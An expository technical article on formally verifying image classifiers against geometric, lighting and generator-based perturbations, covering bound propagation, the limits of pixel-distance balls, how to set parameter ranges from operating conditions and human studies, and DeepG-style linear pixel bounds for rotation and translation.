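# Verifying Neural Networks Against Realistic Image Changes: Geometric, Lighting and Generative-Model Specifications

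## What a verified neural network is proved to do, and why pixel-distance limits fall short

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, which uses mathematics to prove properties of programs. Testing runs a network on a finite list of inputs and counts the mistakes, whereas verification tries to prove that the network behaves correctly on every input in a set, usually an infinite one. For image classifiers, the most common set consists of a photograph and every image that differs from it by a small amount in each pixel. But real camera images mostly change in other ways, such as when the camera tilts or moves, the light fades, or fog comes in. Newer work tries to build the set from changes like these.

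### Specifications, soundness and over-approximation

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set C of inputs, and a property P of the output. The *specification* is the statement "for every x in C, f(x) has property P". *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) poses the problem this way for networks that detect runways during landing. For a classifier, P is usually that the correct class scores higher than every other class. For a controller, P might be that the steering angle stays within a safe range. A proof of the specification is called a *certificate*, and it applies only to inputs in C.

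Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define a verifier as *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and as *complete* if it reports every true property as true. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Soundness matters more for safety, and the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, reflects this in its scoring, which awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Even a sound proof usually applies to the network in exact arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently when a computer rounds the numbers.

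Exact verification takes a lot of computation, since the problem is NP-complete for the common networks built from ReLU units (explained below). Most tools therefore work with an *over-approximation*, a larger and simpler set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce. If every output in this set has property P, so does every output of the network. If some output in the set lacks P, the check is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that output.

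### Bounds on a two-neuron network

The standard way to compute an over-approximation is *bound propagation*: start with upper and lower limits on the inputs and pass them through the network layer by layer. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give an example small enough to do by hand. An aircraft's network receives the distance x to an intruder and the intruder's angle of approach y. It has two hidden neurons, both of the ReLU type, which means that they replace negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output, a steering angle, is

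$$f(x,y) = \text{ReLU}(2x+3y) - \text{ReLU}(x+y).$$

The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 20 when x lies in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5].

With plain intervals, 2x + 3y lies between 11 and 27, and x + y between 5 and 11. Both are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The output then lies between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22, and the proof fails. But no input produces 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only at x = 6, y = 5, and the second falls to 5 only at x = 4, y = 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent even though they share their inputs.

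Linear bounds preserve the dependence on x and y because they carry expressions forward instead of numbers. The output becomes (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16, and this proves the property with a margin.

Splitting the input set also works, even with plain intervals. If we cut the range of y in half, the same arithmetic gives an output in [2, 16] for y in [1, 3] and in [6, 20] for y in [3, 5]. The output never exceeds 20 in either half, so the whole set is safe.

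The example is kind in one respect, because neither ReLU ever receives a negative number. Move the range of y to [−4, 0] and 2x + 3y runs from −4 to 12, so the first ReLU has a bend in the middle of its range and no single line describes it. The remedy is to trap it between two lines. For an input z between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the bounds

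$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-\ell}(z-\ell), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

With ℓ = −4 and u = 12, the upper line is 0.75z + 3. Substituting z = 2x + 3y and subtracting x + y gives 0.5x + 1.25y + 3, which is at most 6. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common rule for the lower line, which sets α = 1 when u is at least |ℓ|. This gives x + 2y, which is at least −4. Choosing α = 0.5 instead gives 0.5y, which is at least −2. The true range of the output is [−2, 6], so the second choice is exact here, while plain intervals give [−6, 12].

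Large verifiers do the same thing at scale. α,β-CROWN, described by Li and colleagues, works backward from the output, replacing neurons with lines until only the inputs remain. This takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training. The tool also adjusts the values of α to tighten the result. In a typical run, it first searches for a counterexample, then tries one pass of bounds, and only then starts splitting, processing tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. It won the 2026 competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

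According to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), splitting the input ranges becomes drastically less efficient as the number of input dimensions grows. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, and cutting each range in half once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers for image networks often split on whether an individual ReLU's input is negative or positive instead. But a set of images described by one rotation angle has only one range to cut.

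### The pixel-distance ball

The usual choice of C for an image classifier is the *pixel-distance ball*, or $L_p$ ball, which contains all images $x$ with $\|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where $x_0$ is a given photograph. Under the max norm ($p = \infty$), the distance between two images is the largest change in any one pixel, so each pixel can vary by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the rest. Under the 2-norm, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

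Pixel-distance limits are popular partly because they are convenient. A photograph and one number define the set, and a max-norm ball is a list of intervals, which bound propagation needs as its starting point. The limits also offer a way to label the images in the set. A specification needs a right answer for every image in C, and nobody can label infinitely many images. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) traces the practice to the idea that a change below some fixed size should never alter an image's class. If that holds, the photograph's label applies to the whole ball.

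Certificates for these balls remain hard to get, even for networks trained to be easy to certify. Ladner and colleagues report figures for such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. For ε = 2/255, or two steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, one network classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. Its *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified by the verifier, is 66.0%. For ε = 8/255, a network of the same design has an accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

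A change of eight steps out of 255 is faint. Moving an edge by one pixel is also hard to notice, but it can produce the largest possible max-norm distance. For example, a 32 by 32 greyscale image, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), might have a black left half and a white right half. Moving the edge one pixel to the right changes only one column of 32 pixels, from white to black. The max-norm distance between the two images is 1, the full range, so a ball around the original must have a radius of at least 1 to contain the shifted image. That ball contains every 32 by 32 greyscale image, including a blank one, the photographic negative and a picture of a dog. A classifier that ever gives two different answers cannot have a certificate on that set.

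The 2-norm works better, but still not well. The image with the shifted edge is at a distance of √32, about 5.7, from the original. A ball of that radius around the original also contains images in which every pixel has changed by 45 steps out of 255, and images in which any 32 pixels have flipped between black and white.

Real photographs have softer edges and smaller distances, but pixel distance is a poor match for human judgement in general. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes a behavioural study in which no pixel norm, for any p from zero to infinity, matched what people perceive as a small change. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a ball excludes some changes that people cannot see, such as shifting the whole image up by one pixel, and includes some that they can, such as noise on a clean, even surface.

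One fix is to give each pixel its own range. In the edge example, only one column would vary and the rest of the image would stay fixed. This is much better than a ball of radius 1, but it still includes images that moving the edge can't produce. The column's 32 pixels darken together as the edge slides across it, so the images it does produce lie on a line, with one degree of freedom. The box around that line lets all 32 pixels vary independently, so it contains every pattern of black and white dots that the column can hold.

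Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) measured the size of this drawback in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*. A *semantic perturbation* is a change that a person would describe in words. Theirs included shifts in hue (the position of a colour on the 360-degree colour wheel) and lightness. They measured the largest shift each method could certify, averaged over 200 test images with randomly chosen wrong labels as targets. The results below are for a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, with hue converted to degrees.

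| How the verifier receives the change | Hue shift | Lightness shift (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-norm ball, one range for all pixels | 0.2° | 0.0004 |
| Separate range for each pixel | 1.7° | 0.001 |
| Hue or lightness itself as the input | 21° | 0.047 |
| The same, with the range split | 58° | 0.244 |
| Smallest shift found to fool the network | 87° | 0.263 |

Every row uses the same network, and only the description of the set changes. That description causes most of the apparent fragility in the first two rows. For lightness, the last certified figure is within about 7% of the shift at which the network actually fails.

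### Sets swept out by a few parameters

The two better rows use a different kind of set. Write the altered image as x′ = g(x, k), where k is a short list of parameters such as an angle or a brightness offset, and let k vary over a box K of intervals, the *parameter range*. The *perturbation set* is then

$$C = \{\, g(x_0, k) : k \in K \,\}.$$

Mohapatra and colleagues point out that the pixel-distance ball is a special case, with one parameter per pixel and a function g that adds each parameter to its pixel. Specifying other transformations helps because they have few parameters. The function g also preserves the constraints that define a transformation. A large enough ball may well contain all the transformed images but loses those constraints, as Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, a paper on camera movement.

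A verifier can check such a set by attaching g to the front of the network and treating f(g(x₀, k)) as one larger network whose only input is k. For a change of contrast c and brightness b, g is just one extra ReLU layer, which existing verifiers can handle. The change turns a pixel value x into z = (1 + c)x + b and clips z to [0, 1], which is the same as computing ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). Rotation is far less linear, and the exact set of rotated images is intractable, so the verifier must over-approximate C before it can analyze the classifier.

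When an image change has few parameters and they are discrete, trying every value is enough. Mohapatra and colleagues ran their networks on every whole-pixel shift of an image, in about a second or less for most networks. An angle is continuous, so a classifier that is right at 30° and at 30.00009° may still be wrong at an angle between them, and only a proof over the interval rules that out.

For verifiers based on linear bounds, splitting a wide range of angles into pieces is necessary as well as convenient. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when such a verifier certifies a set of images in a single pass, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. The average of a digit and its rotated copy shows the two overlaid, which no rotation produces. Over a wide range of angles, such averages can include images of another class, so no single pass can certify a range that wide. Splitting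 the range removes most of the averages. For rotation of CIFAR-10 images, it raised the average certified angle of one network from 0.006° to 14.8°.

The function g can be a formula, a generator or a simulator. Formulas exist for rotation, brightness and a camera that moves in front of a flat sign. For changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as how a road looks on different days, researchers train a *generator*, a neural network that produces images from a few input numbers. One generator in the 2026 competition draws the view of a car ahead from the distance to the car and four *latent variables*, which stand for whatever else varies in the scene. Because a generator is itself a network, a verifier can compute bounds through it as it does through the classifier. To use a simulator, an engineer writes a short scenario program that lists the objects in the scene and the ranges over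 which their positions, the weather and the time of day may vary. Graphics software then renders each case. Bounds are hard to compute through such software, and much of the work with it searches for failures instead of proving their absence.

Wherever g comes from, it adds a premise to the proof. Anyone can check whether an image lies in a pixel-distance ball by subtracting one image from another. A certificate over g(x₀, k) covers the images that g produces, and it applies to a real camera only as far as g matches what the camera would record and K matches the conditions the camera will meet. That is a modest assumption for a rotation formula. For a trained generator, it is an empirical claim about a second neural network, and the proof does not establish it. The question for each of these methods is whether its certificates come closer to what people mean when they ask that a network work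 in fog or with a tilted camera, or whether the hard part of that request is now contained in g, which is assumed to be accurate.

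## Choosing parameter ranges, and when a change alters the correct answer

After choosing a transformation g, an engineer must also specify a parameter range K and a property P. If K is too narrow, the certificate won't cover some conditions the system will encounter, while too wide a range includes images whose correct answer has changed. For example, a handwritten 6 rotated 180 degrees becomes a 9, as Shen points out in *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021), so a network that answers "6" at every angle is wrong at some of them.

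Detecting that a range is too narrow requires comparing K with the angles or light levels that real cameras record, because the proof does not reveal the problem. A range that is too wide may produce a counterexample during verification that is not a mistake. For example, the verifier may report that the network classifies an upside-down 6 as a 9, which is how a person would also read the image. But if training has made the network ignore the change, the problem stays hidden, because the proof succeeds and the certificate guarantees a wrong answer.

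### Changes that alter the answer or erase it

Engineers can detect some excessive ranges without asking anyone to label images. If the perturbation sets of two images with different labels overlap, no classifier can be certified on both, because it would have to give the shared image two labels. Suppose a 6 and a 9 are half-turns of each other. The 6 turned 90 degrees clockwise is the same image as the 9 turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, so a range of 90 degrees in each direction is too wide. A smaller range passes this test but may still be too wide, since people may stop reading a tilted 6 as a 6 well before 90 degrees.

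Darkening can also make any two photographs identical. In the earlier formula for contrast and brightness, z = (1 + c)x + b, a shift of b = −1 turns any picture black after clipping. But the correct answer does not change in the way it does for the 6. A car in the original photograph is still there, but it is no longer visible in the image. Either the range must end before that point, or the property must require a different output beyond it, such as "cannot tell". Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, account for such images by adding a "garbage class" to the possible correct labels.

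Two changes can also be harmless separately and ruinous together. Suppose that an object has brightness 0.4 and its background 0.2. Lowering the brightness by 0.2 gives 0.2 and 0, and halving the contrast (c = −0.5) gives 0.2 and 0.1. The object is visible both times. Doing both gives 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0 for the object and −0.1, clipped to 0, for the background, so the image is black. A box with c in [−0.5, 0] and b in [−0.2, 0] contains this corner, even though each range is acceptable when the other parameter stays at zero. A joint constraint removes it:

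$$0.4\,(1+c) + b \ge 0.1.$$

Inside the box, this keeps the object at least 0.1 brighter than its background. A verifier that splits the box can discard every piece in which no point satisfies the constraint. The drawback is that the range now depends on the photograph, which supplies the values 0.4 and 0.2.

### Networks proved to give the wrong answer

The best measurements of an oversized set's effects come from pixel-distance balls. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied *invariance-based adversarial examples*, in which a change to the image alters the correct answer but not the network's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

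They made theirs from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each test digit, they searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing each candidate to be rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%. They then copied over as little of the match as they could. To do this, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters, tried every combination, and used a generator to score how much each result looked like the new digit. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. A simpler version blended the digit toward its match without changing any pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1.

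Forty people then labelled the altered images. At least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new digit for 48 of the 100 images with few changed pixels and 14 of the 100 blended images. (The paper's summary table gives 55% and 21% instead.) On the blended images that people labelled with a new digit, five of the six networks never agreed with them, and the sixth agreed 5% of the time. But one of those five had no robustness training, so the study could not show that such training caused the disagreement on these images.

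A year later, Tramèr and the same four colleagues made a stronger case. They added a limit of 0.4 on the change to each pixel, and one of them edited 50 digits by hand within that limit. The automatically generated images changed people's answers 37% of the time, and the hand-edited ones 88%. On the generated images that changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for networks with robustness training.

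They also tested a network that had certificates at this limit for 87% of the test digits. On the 100 automated images, its label matched the original 96% of the time and the one people chose 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-edited images, it matched the label people chose 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it guarantees the original label everywhere in the ball, including on images that people read as another digit.

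Test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are clean and centred, and few test images are near the border between two digits. A network can therefore score well using features that people would not accept as defining a digit. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting bright pixels, which is a fairly good way to recognise an 8 in MNIST and is robust to large pixel changes.

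A limit of 0.4 is 102 steps out of 255, far more than the 2 or 8 steps common for colour photographs. Even those smaller limits are closer than they seem to the point where people misread the image. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 steps reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 images.

Replacing pixel distance with a better distance would not solve this in general. If some distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, copying the label of the nearest known image would classify every image correctly. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Setting a parameter range is easier because it only requires a range of angles or brightness levels over which one image keeps its label, and that range can stop well short of the point where the label changes.

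### Ranges from benchmarks

Much of the work on certified digit classifiers allows rotations of up to 30 degrees in each direction. Using the same range lets researchers compare their methods, but it doesn't show that every digit is still legible at 30 degrees or that a real scanner tilts pages that far. Jacobsen and colleagues were more careful. They assumed that 20-degree rotations preserve a digit's label, had people check, and removed the exceptions.

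A specification should set its limit where people start to give a different answer, rather than where they first notice a change, which happens much earlier. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025), which describes a learned measure of how similar two images look to people, places the just-noticeable rotation at about 2.3 to 3.2 degrees. Most digits are still easy to read when rotated by 30 degrees, about ten times as far.

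### Ranges from operating conditions

For a system with a known job, the range can come from the *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions it is designed for. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its domain covers the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold. The aircraft must be within 3 degrees of the centreline, on a vertical path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees, with a pitch between −15 and +5 degrees. The limits on yaw (turning left or right) and roll (banking) tighten as the aircraft comes closer.

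| Distance to the runway threshold | Yaw | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | ±24° | ±30° |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | ±24° | ±15° |
| 2,500 to 280 m | ±18.5° | ±10° |

This is a joint range, because a bank of 25 degrees is acceptable at 5 kilometres but not at 1 kilometre. The angles also affect one another. Pitch and roll are relative to the aircraft's body, while yaw is relative to the runway. If an aircraft banks by 30 degrees and then pitches by 15 degrees about its own wings, its nose also swings sideways by arctan(tan 15° × sin 30°), or about 7.6 degrees. An engineer who sets the three rotations independently can therefore produce a yaw outside the range. Bougacha and colleagues add tolerance margins partly for this reason.

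Operating conditions can also determine the correct answer. At an airport with several runways, Bougacha and colleagues require the network to find a runway only if the aircraft is inside that runway's approach cone. As the aircraft drifts sideways, a runway can stop being a required answer while it remains in plain view. To make this cutoff less abrupt, they define an "extended" domain, in which some parameter exceeds its range but stays within twice the limit. A detector trained without the extended cases found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the extended domain, and one trained with them found 7,808. The second detector scored lower inside the strict domain (0.63 against 0.70 in mean average precision, a standard detection score), partly because correct detections of runways in the extended domain count as false alarms.

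Stated operating conditions do not always match those of real use. LARD 2.0 covers only good weather, partly because some of its image sources cannot render night or bad weather. Teams also choose different ranges for the same task. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use a cone with yaw and roll within 10 degrees and pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. A certificate over their cone would not apply to an aircraft with a yaw of 15 degrees, which LARD 2.0 permits at every distance. They found that only 7,868 (64%) of the 12,212 training images in the original LARD dataset fell inside their cone.

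The system can check a range in use if it is given in physical units, which is a large advantage. Dario and colleagues built a monitor that compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone and rejects any image taken outside it. They assume that satellite positioning and inertial sensors would supply these values in flight. The monitor does not check the weather because the dataset has no record of it.

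### Ranges from experiments on people

An engineer can use the operating conditions to determine what the camera will encounter, but not whether the image will still contain enough information for the right answer. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses people as the standard, so a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the network's.

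The researchers began with 50 image transformations from two software collections and used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to select those that could cause an accident. From these they chose eight: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, colour jitter and shifts in the red, green and blue channels. About 2,000 people recruited online viewed photographs for 200 milliseconds each and answered whether each one contained a car. For each transformation, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images and five others judged each matching original, which gave 80,000 answers in all. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

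The same parameter value can have opposite effects on different images. Brightening helps with a dark photograph and washes out a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the *visual change* between an original x and its altered version x′ instead:

$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image,}\\ 1-\text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

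VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing measure of image quality that estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains. A visual change of 0 means no information is lost, and 1 means none remains.

They then wrote two classes of requirement. *Correctness-preservation* requires the network to be at least as accurate on images with a visual change of up to t_c as on the originals. *Prediction-preservation*, which can be checked without correct labels, requires the network's answers before and after a change to match as often for visual changes of up to t_p as for the slightest ones. The thresholds t_c and t_p are the points at which a statistical test finds a drop in people's accuracy and consistency, respectively.

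| Transformation | t_c, ImageNet photographs | t_p, ImageNet photographs | t_c, CIFAR-10 | t_p, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
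| Colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |

So frost should not lower a network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs until the visual change exceeds 0.84, and should not make its answers less consistent until 0.91. For the small CIFAR-10 images both thresholds fall to 0.61, so a threshold does not carry over from one kind of image to another. Within ImageNet the thresholds were stable, and random subsets with 60% of the images gave similar curves. The contrast row shows that average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. People began to change their answers at 0.28, but their overall accuracy did not fall until 0.77.

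Hu and colleagues compared these thresholds with ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted photographs that has five preset strengths for each corruption. They found that its range was wider than the range people tolerate for brightness, but narrower for frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but a network can fail even when its accuracy barely drops. To pass, the estimated drop in accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less. For ResNet-50, a standard classifier, Gaussian noise lowered the estimated accuracy by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. With that much spread, a network would have to be a full point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, which was impossible for ResNet-50 because its accuracy on clean images was already 99.5%. The estimated drops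 are more informative than the pass/fail results, and ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5 points for the ImageNet models and from 0.8 to 8 points for the CIFAR-10 models.

All of these results come from testing samples of images, so none is a proof. The requirements also concern averages, so a network can meet them and still fail on particular images. A verifier needs a range for each parameter, so an engineer would have to convert a limit on visual change into such ranges. For brightness, the engineer could compute the visual change at many levels for a given photograph and choose an interval that stays under the threshold. A proof over that interval would be sound even if the interval only roughly matched human tolerance.

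A later, larger study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested 7,718 people on 14 corruptions, with 16 categories to choose from. Human accuracy declined slowly as the visual change grew, then fell quickly after a turning point that makes a natural end for a range. The accuracy curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for five kinds of blur, so one experiment can serve for several transformations. But the measure of visual change does not apply to geometric changes, so these experiments provide no limit for rotation or camera movement.

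People's answers are also not a fixed standard. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), 246 people whose answers passed a quality check labelled nearly 20,000 artificial digits designed to be ambiguous, and the researchers used the spread of answers to build a dataset of images on which people vary. A threshold averaged over a population is of little use for such images. Networks can also outperform people. Shen and colleagues found that no network matched people's accuracy over the full range of changes, but a few did better under extreme noise. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues compared networks with 19 people on six artificial distortions, giving people 2.5 seconds to view each image. The best networks equalled or beat the best person on most of the distortions. Human tolerance is therefore a reasonable minimum to demand of a network. If the operating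 conditions exceed that tolerance, the engineer has to decide whether to demand more than people can do or to require the system to hand over control.

### Outputs that should change with the input

So far the correct answer has been a label that ought to stay the same. With y₀ as the label of the original image x₀, the property is

$$\text{for every } k \in K:\quad \arg\max f(g(x_0,k)) = y_0,$$

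where arg max picks the class with the highest score. Many networks in vehicles estimate a quantity instead, and the correct value moves with the camera. If the camera yaws by 5 degrees, its heading changes by 5 degrees, and a good estimate must change too. The property then needs the correct output as a function of the parameter, y(k), and a tolerance τ:

$$\text{for every } k \in K:\quad |f(g(x_0,k)) - y(k)| \le \tau.$$

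For the heading, y(k) = y₀ + k. Suppose K runs from −5 to 5 degrees and τ is 1 degree. If the engineer instead requires the output to stay within 1 degree of its original value, they make the same mistake as requiring a 6 to keep its label through a half-turn. A perfect network fails, because its output correctly changes by up to 5 degrees, while a network that ignores the camera and always outputs y₀ passes with errors of up to 5 degrees.

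The verifier should bound the error, f(g(x₀, k)) − y₀ − k, with k as a shared input. If it bounds the output and the correct value separately, it loses their shared dependence on k, as with plain intervals in the two-neuron example, and even a perfect network appears to have an error of up to 10 degrees.

Some tools accept only fixed limits on the output. In that case the engineer can split K into pieces of width w and prove, on each piece, that the output stays within τ − w/2 of the correct heading at the piece's centre. Within a piece, the correct heading differs from its value at the centre by at most w/2, so the total error is at most τ. With 20 pieces of half a degree each, the verifier has to prove a limit of 0.75 degrees on each piece to guarantee an error of at most 1 degree overall.

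The same form suits a detector that draws a box around a runway. The true box B(k) moves and changes shape with the aircraft's pose, and the property can require the predicted box to overlap it enough. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A common requirement is at least 0.5, but Dario and colleagues chose 0.7 because the application is safety-critical.

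### A procedure for setting the range

1. List the parameters and take a first range for each from the operating conditions, in physical units. Compare it with recorded data from real use. Fix the range before running the verifier, so that it does not shrink to whatever the tool can prove. (A generator's latent variables have no physical units, and the section on aircraft taxiing describes how researchers trim their range.)
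2. Write the correct output as a function of the parameters, with a tolerance if it is a number. Decide where "cannot tell" is the right answer.
3. Produce images at the ends of each range, at the corners of the box and at random points inside. Six parameters give 64 corners. Include difficult originals, such as dark photographs and small objects. Ask several people to label the results without seeing the originals, and let them answer "cannot tell".
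4. Where people disagree with the stated answer, shorten the range, add a joint constraint or correct the stated answer. If the system will meet the excluded conditions anyway, record them as uncovered and assign them to another safeguard.
5. Widen the range to allow for sensor error. If a monitor accepts yaw readings of up to 10 degrees and its sensor can be off by 1 degree, the certificate has to cover 11 degrees.
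6. After verification, look at the counterexamples and also at certified images near the edge of the range. If people side with the network on a counterexample, or against it on a certified image, the specification is wrong and needs correcting before anyone retrains the network.

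## Computing guaranteed pixel bounds for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation

An engineer must express a range such as "every rotation between −10 and 10 degrees" in a form that a network verifier accepts. The best form is a set of linear bounds, which preserve the pixels' shared dependence on the angle. Each pixel needs two lines, one that its value never falls below and one that it never exceeds.

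### From an angle to a pixel value

To rotate a digital image, software takes each pixel of the new image, finds the point in the original that the rotation carries there, and reads the brightness at that point. If it instead moved each original pixel to its new position, most would land off the grid and leave gaps. Let u and v be the new pixel's coordinates, measured rightward and upward from the centre of the image. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) give the inverse formulas in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*.

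| Change | Parameter | Point to read in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle φ | (u cos φ + v sin φ, v cos φ − u sin φ) |
| Scaling | factor 1 + λ | (u / (1 + λ), v / (1 + λ)) |
| Shearing | slant γ | (u − γv, v) |
| Translation | shifts a and b | (u − a, v − b) |

For a combination of changes, the software applies the inverses one after another, starting with the last change. (A change of viewpoint also requires dividing by depth, which the section on camera movement covers.)

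The point usually falls between pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of the four around it. This is *bilinear interpolation*:

$$I(u,v) = \sum_{n,m} x_{n,m}\,\max(0,\,1-|u-m|)\,\max(0,\,1-|v-n|),$$

where $x_{n,m}$ is the original pixel at horizontal position m and vertical position n. At most four terms are nonzero. A point midway between four pixels gets their plain average, and a point on a pixel gets that pixel's value.

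As the angle grows, the point moves along an arc, and the new pixel's value depends on the four pixels around the point. In a 32 by 32 image, a corner pixel is 21.9 pixels from the centre, so a 10-degree rotation moves its point 3.8 pixels. The value changes smoothly while the point stays between the same four pixels, but its slope can change abruptly when the point crosses into the next group. In a 64 by 64 image, the same rotation moves the point about twice as far, so there can be more of these abrupt changes.

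### DeepG: fit a line, then shift it

Interval arithmetic can bound a pixel's value, but each step of the formula, from the sine and cosine to the interpolation, loosens the bound somewhat. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) avoids this accumulated loosening by treating the whole sequence of steps as one function of the transformation parameters. Most later methods derive from its tool, DeepG.

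Write G(k) for the pixel's value at parameter k. DeepG finds a lower line in three steps:

1. It computes G at a number of sampled values of k. A linear program then picks the line A + Bk that stays at or below every sample with the smallest average gap.
2. Between the samples, the true value may still dip below the line. DeepG therefore bounds how fast the residual r(k) = G(k) − A − Bk can change. A number L is a *Lipschitz constant* for r if r never changes by more than L per unit of k. On a cell of width w with midpoint m, this gives

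$$r(k) \;\ge\; r(m) - \frac{L\,w}{2}.$$

The tool divides the range into cells and takes the lowest of the cells' limits, splitting the worst cell repeatedly until the remaining slack is below a chosen tolerance. It then shifts the line by that limit so that the line is valid everywhere in the range.

The upper line works the same way, with the signs reversed. The proof depends on L being a true upper limit, so DeepG computes it by passing intervals through the derivative of the pixel formula. An estimate from samples might be too small, and the line could then fail to bound the pixel's value.

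Balunović and colleagues illustrate the steps with one pixel of a handwritten digit rotated by 0 to 45 degrees. Five samples gave the lower line 1.07 − 0.90φ, with φ in radians. The search showed that the largest violation was between 0.08 and 0.10, so the tool lowered the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90φ. They prove that the lines approach the best possible ones as the number of samples grows and the tolerance shrinks. In practice, few samples are enough. For small rotations combined with scaling, 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01 certified 96.5% of images in 1.2 seconds each, while 10,000 samples and a far smaller tolerance certified 98.2% in 46 seconds each.

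### One pixel by hand

Suppose an image moves to the right by k pixels, with k between 0 and 2. One pixel has the value 0.2, and the two pixels to its left have the values 0.8 and 0.3, nearest first. As the image moves, the pixel takes on these values in turn, so G is 0.2 at k = 0, 0.8 at k = 1 and 0.3 at k = 2. Interpolation along a row is linear, so G is linear between these points.

Suppose also that the tool samples only the two ends of the range. The line through these samples, 0.2 + 0.05k, is already a valid lower bound. It is not a valid upper bound, because at k = 1 it gives 0.25 and the true value is 0.8. The residual rises from 0 to 0.55 and falls back to 0, changing by 0.55 per pixel of shift, so L = 0.55.

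With a single cell, the midpoint is k = 1 and the half-width is 1. The upward correction is 0.55 + 0.55 × 1 = 1.10, which gives the upper line 1.30 + 0.05k. This bound is useless because pixel values never exceed 1. With two cells, the midpoints are 0.5 and 1.5, and the residual at both is 0.275. The correction falls to 0.275 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the upper line becomes 0.75 + 0.05k. This line equals the true value at k = 1, so no smaller correction would be valid and more cells cannot tighten the bound.

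Durand and colleagues average the residual at the two ends of each cell, instead of using the midpoint, and add Lw/2. With one cell, this gives 0 + 0.55 × 2 / 2 = 0.55, which is exact for this pixel.

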